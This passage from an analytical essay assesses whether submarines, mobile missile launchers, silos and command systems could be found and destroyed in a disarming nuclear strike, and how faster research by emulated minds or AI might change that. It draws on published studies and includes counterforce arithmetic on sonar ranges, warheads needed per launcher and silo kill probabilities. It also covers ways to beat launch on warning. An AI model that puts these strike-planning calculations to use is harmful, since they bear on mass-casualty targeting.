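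Tracking software joins detections into paths, but it also joins unrelated false alarms into paths that look just as real. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that, above a certain density of false alarms, which differs between systems, tracking programs can lose their targets even with unlimited computing power. Emulated programmers could bring a tracking system closer to its limit, but that limit depends on the sensors, the ocean and the boat. Combining the raw recordings from many sensors before deciding what is a contact gives better tracks, but it requires sending far more data through the water or along cables, which an enemy can cut.

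An attacker can avoid the search by following each boat from the moment it leaves port. American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, often did this to Soviet boats during the Cold War. They were much quieter than their targets, and Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain so large an advantage. Passive sonar reveals the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the follower has to keep changing course and comparing bearings to estimate how far away the boat is. It also needs to be faster than the boat without becoming audible. A tag fixed to the hull would remove the need to follow the boat, but the boat's own navy could also detect any signal strong enough for the attacker to receive, and divers or robots can inspect the hull in port.

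Underwater drones look like a cheaper way to follow boats. CSIS's *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection* argues that mobile sensors, combined with better data processing, are making submarines increasingly vulnerable. The obvious difficulty is that drones have limited endurance. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy in China calculated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, which takes about twelve and a half days. Following one American boat at that speed through a 77-day patrol would take seven drones in succession.

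Each handover would have to take place wherever the boat was. Stefanick assumes that one drone could call another from no more than 10 kilometres away, and concludes that the attacker would need about 100,000 drones spread over 10 million square kilometres. That figure is probably too high, because a drone could release a buoy to radio a satellite and call a replacement from hundreds of kilometres away. But with a small array and its own motor running, a drone could hear the boat only within a kilometre or so, and the satellite link would not help it stay that close. A nuclear-powered drone would have the endurance, but one that was quiet enough would cost nearly as much as an attack submarine.

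### Three forecasts and the speed of research

The best-known prediction that submarines will no longer be able to hide comes from the Australian National University. In *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) asked whether science and technology would make the oceans transparent by the 2050s. They imagined a dense network of sensors in space, in the air, on the surface, underwater and on the seabed. The sensors would measure everything from sound and magnetism to chemical traces, and computer models of the ocean would pick out anything unusual.

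The team listed ten developments that would affect the answer, including batteries, underwater communication and ways of hiding submarines. They gave every outcome an initial probability of 50 per cent, then judged how strongly one development would drive another. They usually gave 90 per cent to fields that had advanced rapidly for decades and 75 per cent to fields with steadier progress. They added opinions drawn from 16 publications and combined everything using a program called Intelfuze. The resulting probability of transparent oceans was 80 per cent. It fell to 71 per cent for a state without favourable geography and rose to 88 per cent if submarine designers made no progress in avoiding detection. When both conditions applied, it was 83 per cent.

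These probabilities summarise the team's opinions. The model contains no detection ranges, numbers of sensors or costs, and with inputs of 75 and 90 per cent, an answer of about 80 is unsurprising. Some of the evidence is only distantly related to the subject. For example, a paper on detecting sharks from DNA in seawater supports a 90 per cent rating for sensors that can find the quietest submarines. One 2015 report supplies opinions on eight of the ten developments, so the evidence is less independent than it appears. Bradbury and colleagues themselves warn against reading scientific precision into the figures. They also define a transparent ocean as one in which sensors can detect a submarine, but detection is only the first thing an attacker needs.

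Stefanick, a fellow at the Brookings Institution who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, examines search and tracking in detail and reaches the opposite conclusion. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years, and the means of protecting them to improve faster than the means of threatening them. Most new sensors and drones are easier to use close to home, where a navy can lay cables, recharge drones, control the air and record the background noise for years. A navy hunting another country's submarines has to operate the same equipment secretly and far from its bases.

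The most recent assessment, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026), agrees with him. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, sensors in space and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, that the improvement is gradual, and that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. His conclusion covers forces that can survive today, so it does not apply to a fleet that is already easy to follow. The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology*, however, suggests that several digital technologies advancing together may gradually make detection more reliable.

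All these forecasts are based on an ordinary pace of research. Bradbury and colleagues project the progress of recent decades forward to the 2050s. If they are right, emulated researchers would bring that date closer, but perhaps only slightly, because Schons guesses that the first human emulation might appear in the late 2040s. Stefanick explicitly assumes that sensors and data processing will improve in parallel in the United States, Russia and China. That would no longer be true if one country had a large research lead. Its rival would still have the advantage of fighting close to home, but would have older equipment and might not know which detection methods it had to evade.

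His other arguments do not depend on who is ahead. Sound spreads and noise interferes in the same way for everyone. A network covering an ocean needs thousands of devices, which ships must lay and crews must maintain in view of the rival's satellites. Faster thinking would shorten that work only slightly.

Faster research would cast the most doubt on Sanchez's finding. A gradual gain could still be large if several decades of it arrived at once, and the table shows that a project that would be absurd with a 6 dB gain becomes affordable with 20 dB. The limits on array gain and listening time suggest that software alone would yield much less than 20 dB against a boat that is already very quiet. His evidence concerns AI programs rather than emulated people, but both would work with the same recordings and the same noise.

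None of the three can rule out the discovery of a new way to detect submarines. Stefanick advises the United States to keep studying the ocean so that it doesn't miss some new combination of physical effects, sensors and software that would reveal its boats. A leading state could set thousands of emulated physicists to look for one. Half a century of well-funded work by two superpowers produced no publicly known method, which is evidence that there may be nothing easy to find, but weaker evidence about what a thousand times the effort would find.

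### Russian, Chinese and American boats

Russian and Chinese missile submarines stay mostly in protected home waters, which strategists call bastions. Russia uses the Barents and Kara Seas in the Arctic and the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific. China is thought to use parts of the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea and possibly the shallow Bohai Gulf. Each country's bastions cover very roughly 3 million square kilometres. Aircraft, surface ships, minefields and seabed sensors guard them. The main threat is American attack submarines that enter undetected.

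Stefanick works out how long such a hunt would take. He gives each of five missile submarines its own region of 600,000 square kilometres, lets the Americans know the boundaries, and assigns two attack submarines to each region. They detect everything within 10 kilometres, never raise a false alarm and move at 10 kilometres an hour, so the pair covers 400 square kilometres an hour. Searching the region once takes 63 days. If the boat moves about at random it may slip into water that the hunters have already searched, and the chance of having found it after *t* days is

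$$P = 1 - e^{-t/63}.$$

Reaching 95 per cent takes about 180 days. Ten times the detection range would reduce this to 18 days, which is still far too slow for a surprise attack.

The calculation overstates the hunters' chances because it assumes that nobody is looking for them. Every day spent searching gives the seabed sensors another chance to detect an attack submarine, and a missile submarine can lead a suspected follower past those sensors. Ten attack submarines is also a fifth of the American fleet, and in a war over Taiwan the navy would want them for sinking ships. The only plausible plan is therefore to follow the missile submarines from port in peacetime, starting well before the crisis.

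Russia's submarines are the harder of the two fleets to follow. Its newer Borei class may be approaching American submarines in quietness. Russia has also been building a network of seabed sensors called Harmony. Noise in the Barents Sea has recently risen by about 10 dB a decade as shipping has increased. The noise helps hide quiet submarines on both sides, including American ones trying to enter the area. However, Finland's membership of NATO has put Russia's northern bases within 200 kilometres of allied territory.

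China's boats are noisier, though estimates differ. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated China's current class as easier to detect than Russian attack submarines of the late Cold War. A Chinese source from the early 2000s claimed a noise level of 120 dB. It is uncertain whether that figure is comparable with the 110 dB in the earlier example. If it is, the detection range rises from one kilometre to just over three, and about 95,000 sensors would cover the Chinese bastions. A retired American intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that Chinese boats were still not loud enough for the US Navy to be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun.

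A Chinese missile submarine going on patrol must travel about 500 kilometres from the main base on Hainan to reach the deeper parts of the South China Sea, which takes more than two days at slow speed. If the United States held the research lead, it would already have recordings to analyse, because it and its allies operate hydrophones at the exits from Chinese and Russian waters. But those exits matter less than they used to, because China's newest submarine-launched missile has an estimated range of 9,000 to 10,000 kilometres, enough for a submarine to hit much of the western United States without leaving home waters.

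American boats, by contrast, patrol alone across tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, and Stefanick calls them essentially invulnerable at sea. Even with his generous assumptions, searching their patrol areas would take at least ten times as long as searching the bastions. The boats are easiest to detect as they leave port, and the US Navy escorts them until they can dive in safe water.

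China is the state most likely to challenge them. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China is partway through arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War. Chinese engineers completed a fibre-optic hydrophone array in 2010, and in 2017 state media announced a plan to spend about $300 million over five years on a surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. The national marine laboratory in Qingdao leads a "Transparent Ocean" initiative, which includes work on satellite lidar meant to locate submarines as deep as 500 metres. A related satellite mission, Guanlan, is intended to measure the upper layers of the sea for scientific purposes. Its designers' talk of a transparent ocean has caused more alarm than its engineering justifies.

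Some Chinese articles claim that AI-directed hunting could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. According to Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, object that this would require several layers of connected active and passive sensors, and presumably a lot of data on how the target sounds. China can meet those conditions in its own seas, where its sensor network protects Chinese submarines and endangers American attack submarines. But American missile submarines have no need to go near that network.

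Even with a research lead, China would therefore start with few useful recordings of the submarines it most needed to find. It would first have to build sensors and place them across waters where the US Navy operates freely, unless its researchers discovered a way to detect submarines from space.

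## Could mobile missile launchers be tracked and hit?

A missile launcher on land has less cover than a submarine, because light and radar waves travel freely through air. The largest launchers are trucks about 20 metres long, and commercial satellites already produce radar images that show details as small as a quarter of a metre. Since the United States has no mobile launchers, better tracking would help it attack Russia or China but would not help China attack the United States.

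When ordered to leave their garrisons, launcher crews drive to remote areas and move between hiding places. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that crews can move in short bursts, at night or under thick cloud, when they are hardest to track. An attacker has to notice each move soon after it happens, distinguish the launcher from ordinary trucks, and hit it before it has gone far.

The Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021), a sample research proposal, points out that some launchers will probably be hidden when a government decides whether to strike. The attacker therefore has to follow each launcher for days or weeks beforehand, in all weather, and keep estimating where it could have gone since the last sighting.

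### The hunt for Iraqi Scuds in 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired nearly 90 Scuds, Soviet-designed missiles with conventional warheads, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The American-led coalition controlled the air and flew more than a thousand sorties against the launchers and the sites that supported them. Aircrews and special forces reported destroying about 100 launchers. The US Air Force's official survey after the war could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any, and concluded that most of the targets reported destroyed were decoys, tanker trucks or other vehicles.

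The coalition often knew roughly where a launcher was, because the flash of a launch is visible from far away. Patrolling aircrews saw 42 launches but located the launcher precisely enough to bomb it only eight times. Iraqi crews drove off within minutes. Against a nuclear force, the flash would be no help, because the missile would already be in flight.

The coalition's sensors in 1991 were poor by present standards. JSTARS, an American aircraft whose radar detects moving vehicles, was first deployed that year. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that the United States could now hunt mobile launchers with far better radar satellites, drones and unattended ground sensors. They are right that the 1991 hunt is weak evidence of what sensors can find today, but it is better evidence of how much a poorly equipped defender can achieve by using decoys and leaving launch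 sites quickly, even in open desert.

### Cameras and radar in orbit

Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that places on land have both for about 30 per cent of all hours. They checked the hourly weather in 2021 at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. All four were visible from above at the same time in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours, a figure that more camera satellites would not change.

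Satellite radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes that a satellite collects along its path, as if it had a much larger antenna, and produces images sharp enough to show parked vehicles. Moving-target radar uses the Doppler effect to detect vehicles, because echoes from a moving vehicle have a slightly different frequency from echoes off the ground around it. It covers a much wider area than the sharp images do, but it loses a launcher as soon as the launcher parks. To follow one launcher through a day, operators would have to keep switching between the two types of radar without confusing the launcher with another truck.

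Fetter and Sankaran use a 2007 report by the US Congressional Budget Office to show how coverage depends on the number of satellites. The most capable network in the report had 21 satellites and would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and operate for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution 20 to 40 per cent of the time. On the most optimistic assumptions, it could have observed fairly fast vehicles 40 to 67 per cent of the time. Imaging the area 75 per cent of the time would have taken 88 satellites, or 300 at ten-centimetre resolution. Each extra satellite would have cost about a billion dollars, so neither of these larger networks would have been funded.

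Even 75 per cent coverage is low for a disarming strike. If ten launchers were far enough apart for their coverage to be independent, all ten would be in view at once less than 6 per cent of the time.

Satellites have become much cheaper since 2007. The Finnish company ICEYE has launched 18 radar satellites that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5 million to $10 million each. Three hundred of them would cost at most $3 billion, a hundredth of the older estimate. This comparison understates the cost of tracking missile launchers, because a radar in orbit needs a lot of power or a large antenna to cover much ground, and detecting slow vehicles from a fast satellite is harder than taking pictures. But the price of launching a kilogram has also fallen, from about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle to $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, so cost is less of an obstacle to tracking than it once was.

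Governments are already building larger satellite networks. China launched more than 400 satellites in about two years to 2024, as part of an effort to use space for military surveillance and targeting. In his 2026 essay on counterforce, pimpale reports that the United States is developing new radar satellites to track moving targets. Their number is classified, but one aim is persistent coverage. He thinks both countries could have continuous radar coverage by 2030. Even if it took until 2040, the networks would be in orbit before the first human emulation on Schons's timetable.

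### Twenty-four minutes between passes

Lieber and Press's article is the best-known argument that technology has begun to expose mobile launchers. They model a search of North Korea's roads in which a radar satellite passes over every 24 minutes and drones watch from longer range. A review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, summarizes their reasoning that Cold War sensors provided occasional snapshots, while modern ones monitor persistently and transmit data in real time. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) agrees that the United States and others have a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces.

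Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, doubt that passes every 24 minutes, even with drones, would be enough to track launchers whose crews use concealment and deception. They also object that the model gives the attacker full use of its sensors and data, with no interference from the defender. That assumption is plausible only in a surprise attack, not in a conventional war that has escalated. The objection is serious because most launchers would be in garrison during a surprise attack. Tracking matters mainly after they have dispersed, and by then the defender has every reason to jam or attack the sensors.

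North Korea is narrow enough for drones outside its borders to observe much of the country, but most of Russia and China is far beyond the range of their sensors. Drones would have to fly over defended territory there, which they cannot do in peacetime and might not survive in a war. Satellites would therefore have to do nearly all the tracking of Russian and Chinese mobile launchers, which are the two largest such forces.

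A newsletter of the American Physical Society published an exchange about Lieber and Press's article in 2018. Alvin Saperstein objected that they had not established any serious threat to missile submarines. Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT said the section on sensors listed only trends that favoured the hunter. They agreed that sensors would improve, but said that ways of defeating them would improve too, and that the article had not compared the two. Lieber and Press conceded that countermeasures can work, but replied that launcher crews now have a much harder job, because they must time their moves to avoid a growing number of radar satellites and also deal with ground sensors. They expect rich countries to keep their forces safe more easily than poor ones.

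In his 2021 doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald designed several constellations of radar satellites and ran many randomised simulations to estimate how often each would detect a launcher. He modelled how the attacker's uncertainty about the launcher's position grew between detections, and worked out how to cover the resulting area with nuclear explosions. He then tested the constellations in model attacks on a large nuclear force and a smaller one. Tracking required 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and would cost a few hundred billion dollars. He nevertheless concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to endanger mobile missiles, because the defender could defeat the satellites with measures that were cheap or already available.

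That is several billion dollars per satellite, far above commercial prices, so the cost may fall. A leading state that built radar satellites at close to commercial prices could afford far more than 50. MacDonald's conclusion about countermeasures does not depend on the price.

### How many warheads one launcher takes

A simplified version of the bombardment problem shows why delay matters so much. Suppose a launcher drives at 30 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction, and a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres. That radius is roughly right for a 90-kiloton warhead exploding above an unprotected truck. If *v* is the launcher's speed, *t* the time from the last sighting to the explosion and *r* the warhead's destructive radius, dividing the area of uncertainty by the area that one warhead covers gives

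$$n = \frac{\pi v^2t^2}{\pi r^2} = \left(\frac{vt}{r}\right)^2.$$

This is a minimum, because circles cannot cover an area without overlapping.

| Last sighting to explosion | Farthest the launcher could be | Area of uncertainty | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 6 km | 113 km² | at least 4 |
| 30 minutes | 15 km | 707 km² | at least 25 |
| 40 minutes | 20 km | 1,257 km² | at least 45 |
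| 64 minutes | 32 km | 3,217 km² | at least 114 |

The 40-minute row allows ten minutes to recognise the launcher and order the attack, and 30 minutes for a long-range missile to arrive. Attacking 100 launchers with 45 warheads each would take 4,500 warheads, more than the usable American stockpile of about 3,700. The last row adds 24 minutes, in case the launcher set off just after the previous satellite pass.

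Pimpale notes that a missile fired from a submarine near the coast can reach inland targets in under ten minutes. With another two minutes for recognition and orders, the result is the very different one in the top row, where hitting 100 launchers would take about 400 warheads, which the United States could spare. However, a submarine close to a hostile coast risks detection, and launchers deep in Siberia or western China are farther away. A missile that could receive a new target position late in its flight would have a similar effect, since launchers would have only the time after the last update to move away.

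Roads can also help the attacker. If the launcher must stay on a single road with no turnoffs, the attacker needs to cover only a line. With a 40-minute delay, that takes about seven warheads instead of 45. Most road networks would fall between these two cases, and a launcher that can drive across open country is closer to the 45-warhead case.

### What recognition software changes

Winter-Levy thinks that AI could shrink the area an attacker must search and bombard by orders of magnitude. He says the United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of pictures for training recognition software. Faster processing alone would shrink the area much less than he suggests. In the 40-minute case, instant recognition and orders would cut the delay to 30 minutes and the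 warheads needed per launcher from 45 to 25. The remaining 30 minutes are the missile's flight time, which better image analysis would not shorten.

Accuracy matters more than speed here. A program might search for 100 launchers among a million ordinary trucks, recognising 99 per cent of the launchers but mistaking one truck in a thousand for a launcher. It would report about 1,100 launchers, 1,000 of which would be ordinary trucks. Even at four warheads for each reported launcher, the attacker would need about 4,400. If the program mistook only one truck in 100,000, there would be about ten false reports, and the attacker would need around 440 warheads. Better recognition could therefore turn an impossible attack into one that a large nuclear power could at least attempt, though the program would still miss one launcher in a hundred.

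Emulated analysts could examine the doubtful images, though the early ones would add little. Twenty emulations working at five times human speed, and spending one subjective minute on each image, would get through 1,100 images in 11 minutes. A team of 100 human analysts would take the same time at a tiny fraction of the cost. Later, thousands of cheap copies could finish in seconds. They could also study years of stored images to learn which routes, shelters and support vehicles each unit uses.

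Horowitz and colleagues describe two ways to deceive image-recognition programs. The defender can alter an object so that the program misidentifies it with high confidence, or corrupt the program's training data. In 2019 they knew of no complete solution to the first problem. An emulated analyst should be less vulnerable to tricks aimed at computer programs, but convincing decoys can also deceive people, as they did over Iraq. No analyst could identify a launcher inside a tunnel from a picture of the hillside.

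### Nets, decoys and gaps in coverage

Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a launcher crew can know when none will be overhead. The Stanton Foundation proposal suggests moving only during these gaps and hiding while a satellite passes. With a pass every 24 minutes, a launcher at 30 kilometres an hour could travel up to 12 kilometres in each gap. After five such moves without a sighting, it could be 60 kilometres from its last known position, and the attacker would need at least 400 warheads for that launcher alone. If the gaps were two minutes, the launcher could travel only one kilometre in each, so this tactic becomes much less useful with more satellites.

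MacDonald argued in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023) that earlier writers had greatly underestimated how hard tracking is because they assumed launcher crews would operate badly. He thinks simple changes in how crews operate could already keep the missiles safe. But he may himself be assuming that crews will follow a demanding timetable for weeks without mistakes. Much of the detailed case against tracking comes from him. Lalwani takes her list of countermeasures partly from a later paper of his, and the Stanton proposal closely resembles his work. His reasoning is sound, but it would be more reassuring if other researchers had tested it with their own models.

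Several of the measures on Lalwani's list need no advanced technology. Crews can cover stretches of road with netting, so that a launcher can enter and then leave unseen by any of several exits. Cloth netting blocks only cameras, but wire mesh also reflects radar if its holes are much smaller than the radar's wavelength, which is typically a few centimetres. Driving faster is also effective, because doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the number of warheads needed to cover the area it could have reached.

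Decoys multiply the number of warheads an attacker needs, even when its tracking is excellent. If nine convincing decoys accompanied each of 100 launchers, an attacker that needed four warheads per vehicle would have to use 4,000 instead of 400. The decoys would have to move, park and reflect radar as launchers do, and the defender would have to make them more realistic as the attacker got better at recognizing them. They could still cost far less than the nuclear warheads used against them.

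Tunnels hide launchers best but take the longest to prepare. Pimpale lists both tunnels and decoys as countermeasures that a defender could build relatively quickly. That seems right for decoys but doubtful for tunnels large enough for a 20-metre truck, unless the defender already has them. Whether any of these measures would be ready in time depends on how much warning the defender gets.

The defender can also attack the satellites. At night and under cloud the attacker depends on radar alone, so jamming the radar satellites or destroying some would reopen gaps in coverage. Burdette (2025) notes the conventional view that the side attacking satellites has the advantage over the side protecting them. Fetter and Sankaran think large constellations would be much more resilient, because the owner could launch dozens of replacements at a time. Their example is Starlink, SpaceX's communications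 network, which had more than 5,800 working satellites in April 2024. A radar network of 50 or 100 could absorb far fewer losses. Lalwani considers attacks on satellites unlikely in peacetime because they would be provocative, though a state that feared for its nuclear forces in a crisis might accept that risk.

A leading state might try to hide its radars. Pimpale suggests that the United States could secretly add radar to new Starlink satellites, or use existing ones to pick up echoes of radar pulses sent from another source. He proposes this for detecting submarine wakes, but launchers on land would be easier to detect. The present satellites cannot send strong enough pulses, and adding that ability would take new hardware and many satellite launches. If the plan worked, launcher crews could no longer time their moves to known gaps in radar coverage, and would have to rely on nets, tunnels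 and decoys at all times.

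## Could silos and command systems be disabled before missiles are launched?

Unlike submarines and mobile launchers, missile silos are in publicly known positions, so an attacker doesn't have to search for them. The attacker must land a warhead close enough to destroy the missile inside before the crew launches it.

### How accuracy defeats hardening

Engineers rate a silo by the peak blast pressure that its missile can survive. *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* (Snyder 2024) puts this at 2,000 pounds per square inch (psi) for American silos, about 136 times normal air pressure, and at 900 to 1,500 psi for Russian ones. Snyder sees little reason to think that Chinese silos are stronger than Russian ones. The missile usually fails before the concrete does, because the blast wave shakes the ground and the silo with it, and the missile hits the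 silo wall. A wider shaft or better shock absorbers would help, but American engineers worked on the problem for years without getting past 2,000 psi.

The lethal radius of an explosion is the greatest distance at which it still destroys the target. For a one-megaton warhead and an American silo, it is 369 metres. The radius grows with the cube root of the explosive power, so a 90-kiloton warhead, with less than a tenth of the power, still has a lethal radius of about 165 metres. If warheads scatter evenly around the silo, the chance that one working warhead destroys it is

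$$P = 1 - 0.5^{(LR/CEP)^2},$$

where *LR* is the lethal radius and *CEP*, the "circular error probable", is the median miss distance. When the two are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. Halving the miss distance raises it to 94 per cent. An attacker who wanted the same improvement from a bigger explosion would need eight times the power.

Some missiles also fail in flight. The table shows an attack on 400 silos, with two 90-kiloton warheads aimed at each, assuming every warhead has an 80 per cent chance of arriving and exploding.

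| Median miss distance | Chance that a working warhead destroys the silo | Chance including failures | Silos left of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330 m | 16% | 13% | 305 |
| 165 m | 50% | 40% | 144 |
| 83 m | 94% | 75% | 25 |
| 41 m | almost 100% | 80% | 16 |

Perfect accuracy would also leave 16 silos, because by the last row nearly all the survivors are silos whose two warheads both failed.

The table somewhat overstates the attacker's chances. Snyder warns that the formula overrates warheads below one megaton, because a smaller explosion pushes on the ground for a shorter time. Both warheads may also miss on the same side of the silo because of a constant error, or bias. Engineers cannot entirely rule out bias, because test flights don't follow the routes of a real attack. Leitenberg (2026) lists bias among the constraints on counterforce, along with unreliable missiles.

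### The accuracy findings of Lieber and Press

Lieber and Press applied this kind of model to American missiles in their 2017 article. A shorter version, *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*, reports that in 1985 a warhead from the best American land-based missile had a 54 per cent chance of destroying a Soviet silo, while a submarine-launched warhead had a less than 10 per cent chance. By 2018 the chances were about 75 per cent for the land-based warhead and about 80 per cent for the submarine-launched one. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief on the same research, gives 90 per cent for the submarine-launched warhead.

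Submarine missiles improved most because crews can now determine their position precisely before firing and because the warheads have a new fuze. The fuze measures how far the warhead has strayed from its planned path and adjusts the height at which it explodes. A warhead about to overshoot explodes higher, and therefore sooner, while one falling short explodes lower, after getting closer to the target. Lieber and Press estimate that the fuze alone more than doubled the American submarine fleet's ability to destroy hardened targets.

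Accuracy also reduces fratricide, in which one attacking warhead destroys another. Two warheads aimed at the same silo must arrive at least three to five seconds apart, or the first explosion may disable the second. Six to eight seconds after an explosion near the ground, a dust cloud forms that would destroy any later warhead, and the heavier dust takes about 20 minutes to settle. A missile launched from a surviving silo could still get through the dust because it moves more slowly. Attackers therefore gained little from sending more than two warheads at a silo. But this protection depends on a warhead exploding nearby without destroying the silo, and Lieber and Press argue that such near misses have almost disappeared. A warhead that never arrives raises no dust, so another can follow it.

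Lieber and Press consider an attack on 200 silos with two warheads each. The 1985 missiles would have left 42 silos, and they say that a comparable attack in 2018 could destroy every one. The figure of 42 follows from the 54 per cent chance that a warhead destroys its silo, but the newer chances of 80 and 90 per cent would still leave eight and two silos. To destroy them all, the attacker must send more warheads or replace those that fail. Lieber and Press describe how crews could replace failures by noticing that a missile has failed and reprogramming a spare within minutes to hit its target. They do not know whether American war plans include this, and it would not work when a warhead fails in its last seconds of flight.

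They also argue that accuracy could make a nuclear attack far less deadly for civilians. The Arms Control Association's *Should Nuclear Weapons Be Made Less Lethal?* estimates that a 200-kiloton warhead would flatten about 80 square kilometres, and that fallout from a ground-level explosion could kill unsheltered people over a much larger area. Most of that fallout comes from soil drawn into the fireball. An accurate attacker could use a weaker weapon and explode it high enough to avoid drawing in soil. Lieber and Press (2016) write in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that such attacks would create virtually no fallout. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, describes the drop in civilian deaths as radical.

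That claim is harder to sustain for silos than for softer targets. The weakest American nuclear weapon explodes with the force of about 300 tons of TNT. It would have to explode within about 27 metres of a strong Russian silo to destroy it, so a 94 per cent chance of success requires a median miss of less than 14 metres. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes an explosion at ground level and uses a formula that overrates small weapons. A disarming strike would also have to destroy command posts, some of them in cities. In *Comments on “The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability”* (2017), the physicist Frank von Hippel considers millions of deaths inevitable in a surprise attack on Russia or China. Low-yield weapons might greatly reduce the death toll of an attack on a few isolated sites, but an attack on a large arsenal would still kill many people.

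The critics have mostly accepted the figures on silos. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Snyder and Pelopidas objected instead that Lieber and Press had no valid technical basis for doubting the safety of American submarines. They cited a 1980s estimate that these boats emit 90 to 110 decibels. At 90 decibels, the sonar in the earlier example would detect a boat only within 100 metres. In 2018, before China built its three new silo fields, Carr and MacDonald called the point about silos credible but of limited strategic importance, because only the United States and Russia kept a large share of their weapons in them. Lieber and Press answered that many countries also rely on other hardened sites, including command posts and reinforced shelters for aircraft and mobile missiles.

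### How much more could research add?

The United States has very little accuracy left to gain. Lieber and Press now regard reliability as the main obstacle, and the figures in the table support this. With a median miss of 83 metres, raising reliability from 80 to 95 per cent would leave about five of 400 silos intact, compared with 16 if accuracy became perfect but reliability stayed at 80 per cent. China or Russia might have more accuracy to gain, but Lieber and Press say that the necessary guidance technology is widely available, so neither country would need emulated researchers to get it.

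Making missiles reliable takes mostly physical work. Emulated engineers could find design faults by analysis, but their government would still want proof that the missiles work. To be 95 per cent confident that a missile works at least 95 per cent of the time, it would need 59 successful test flights in a row. Showing 99 per cent reliability with the same confidence would take 299, and each flight uses up a missile. Aiming two warheads at each of the 450 American silos would also take 900 warheads, well above China's whole stockpile of about 620.

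A research lead might contribute more to non-nuclear attacks. Snyder calculated the effect of two American cruise missiles, the Tomahawk and the JASSM, that burrow into the ground beside a silo before exploding. If they reach the silo, with a median miss of under three metres, their chance of destroying the missile inside is typically well above 90 per cent. Lieber and Press were more doubtful in 2016, because jamming, air defences and bad weather can all reduce accuracy, and even the largest conventional bomb has the explosive power of only three to five tons of TNT. Snyder's physics is more detailed, but hundreds of missiles would still have to get past a large country's defences.

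### Launching before the warheads arrive

These calculations apply only to missiles still in their silos. Von Hippel notes that a ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, but only about 10 minutes to reach Moscow from the North Atlantic off Norway.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country's satellites and radars need three minutes to detect and confirm an attack, its leaders need six to confer and decide, and its crews need four to receive the order, check it and fire. Its missiles would leave 13 minutes after the attack was launched, which is 17 minutes before a warhead with a 30-minute flight would arrive but three minutes after one with a ten-minute flight would.

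Even a small chance of a launch on warning outweighs any remaining gain in accuracy. In the example that leaves 25 silos of 400, a one-in-ten chance that the rival launches all its missiles before they are hit raises the average number that escape destruction from 25 to more than 60. Perfect accuracy would lower that average by only about eight. In any one attack, the attacker would face either a few dozen missiles or all 400, rather than the average.

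An attacker might hope that the rival's leaders would hesitate, since they have received false alarms before. In 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected off clouds as American missiles, and in 1995 Russian operators mistook a scientific rocket launched from a Norwegian island for a submarine missile. An American technician once caused a false alarm by playing a training tape without telling the warning centre's staff. As far as anyone knows, officers or leaders recognised or ignored every such alarm in time. They might also take a real attack for a false alarm, but hundreds of missiles, detected by satellites and then by radar, would be much harder to dismiss than a single rocket.

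Firing from nearby submarines is the surest way to leave the rival too little time to launch. Russia has slightly fewer than 150 silos, so aiming two warheads at each would take about 300, which four American submarines could carry at their normal load. Submarine launches are also harder to detect than launches from land because they can come from unexpected directions. But silos deep inside Russia are farther from the sea than Moscow is, so missiles would take longer to reach them, and the submarines would have to gather undetected near a hostile coast. Missiles fired by Russian and Chinese submarines from their home waters would take much closer to 30 minutes than ten to hit American silos.

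Of the three countries, China is the easiest to strike before it launches its silo-based missiles. In 2017 von Hippel wrote that China had no early-warning system and so could not launch on warning, but the system it is now building should allow it to.

Faster research could produce weapons that shorten or avoid the warning. Weapons in low orbit might reach the ground within minutes, but each would pass over a given silo field only briefly, so the attacker would need many more weapons than targets and would have to put them all in orbit beforehand. Cruise missiles fly low and lack the bright rocket plume that warning satellites detect. They are also slower than sound, so a flight of 1,000 kilometres takes at least 50 minutes. A cruise missile attack could succeed only if hundreds of missiles crossed the country undetected for most of an hour and arrived almost together, because the first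 explosion would alert the crews of the remaining silos.

### Attacks on warning, leaders and communications

An attacker can also try to lengthen the 13 minutes. *NC3 and Crisis Instability* (Press, 2019) points out that an attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems can delay the warning, the decision or the order long enough for other weapons to destroy the missiles, without having to paralyse the systems. The attacker in the example would have to add more than 17 minutes of delay if its weapons had a 30-minute flight, or just over two minutes if they had a 15-minute flight.

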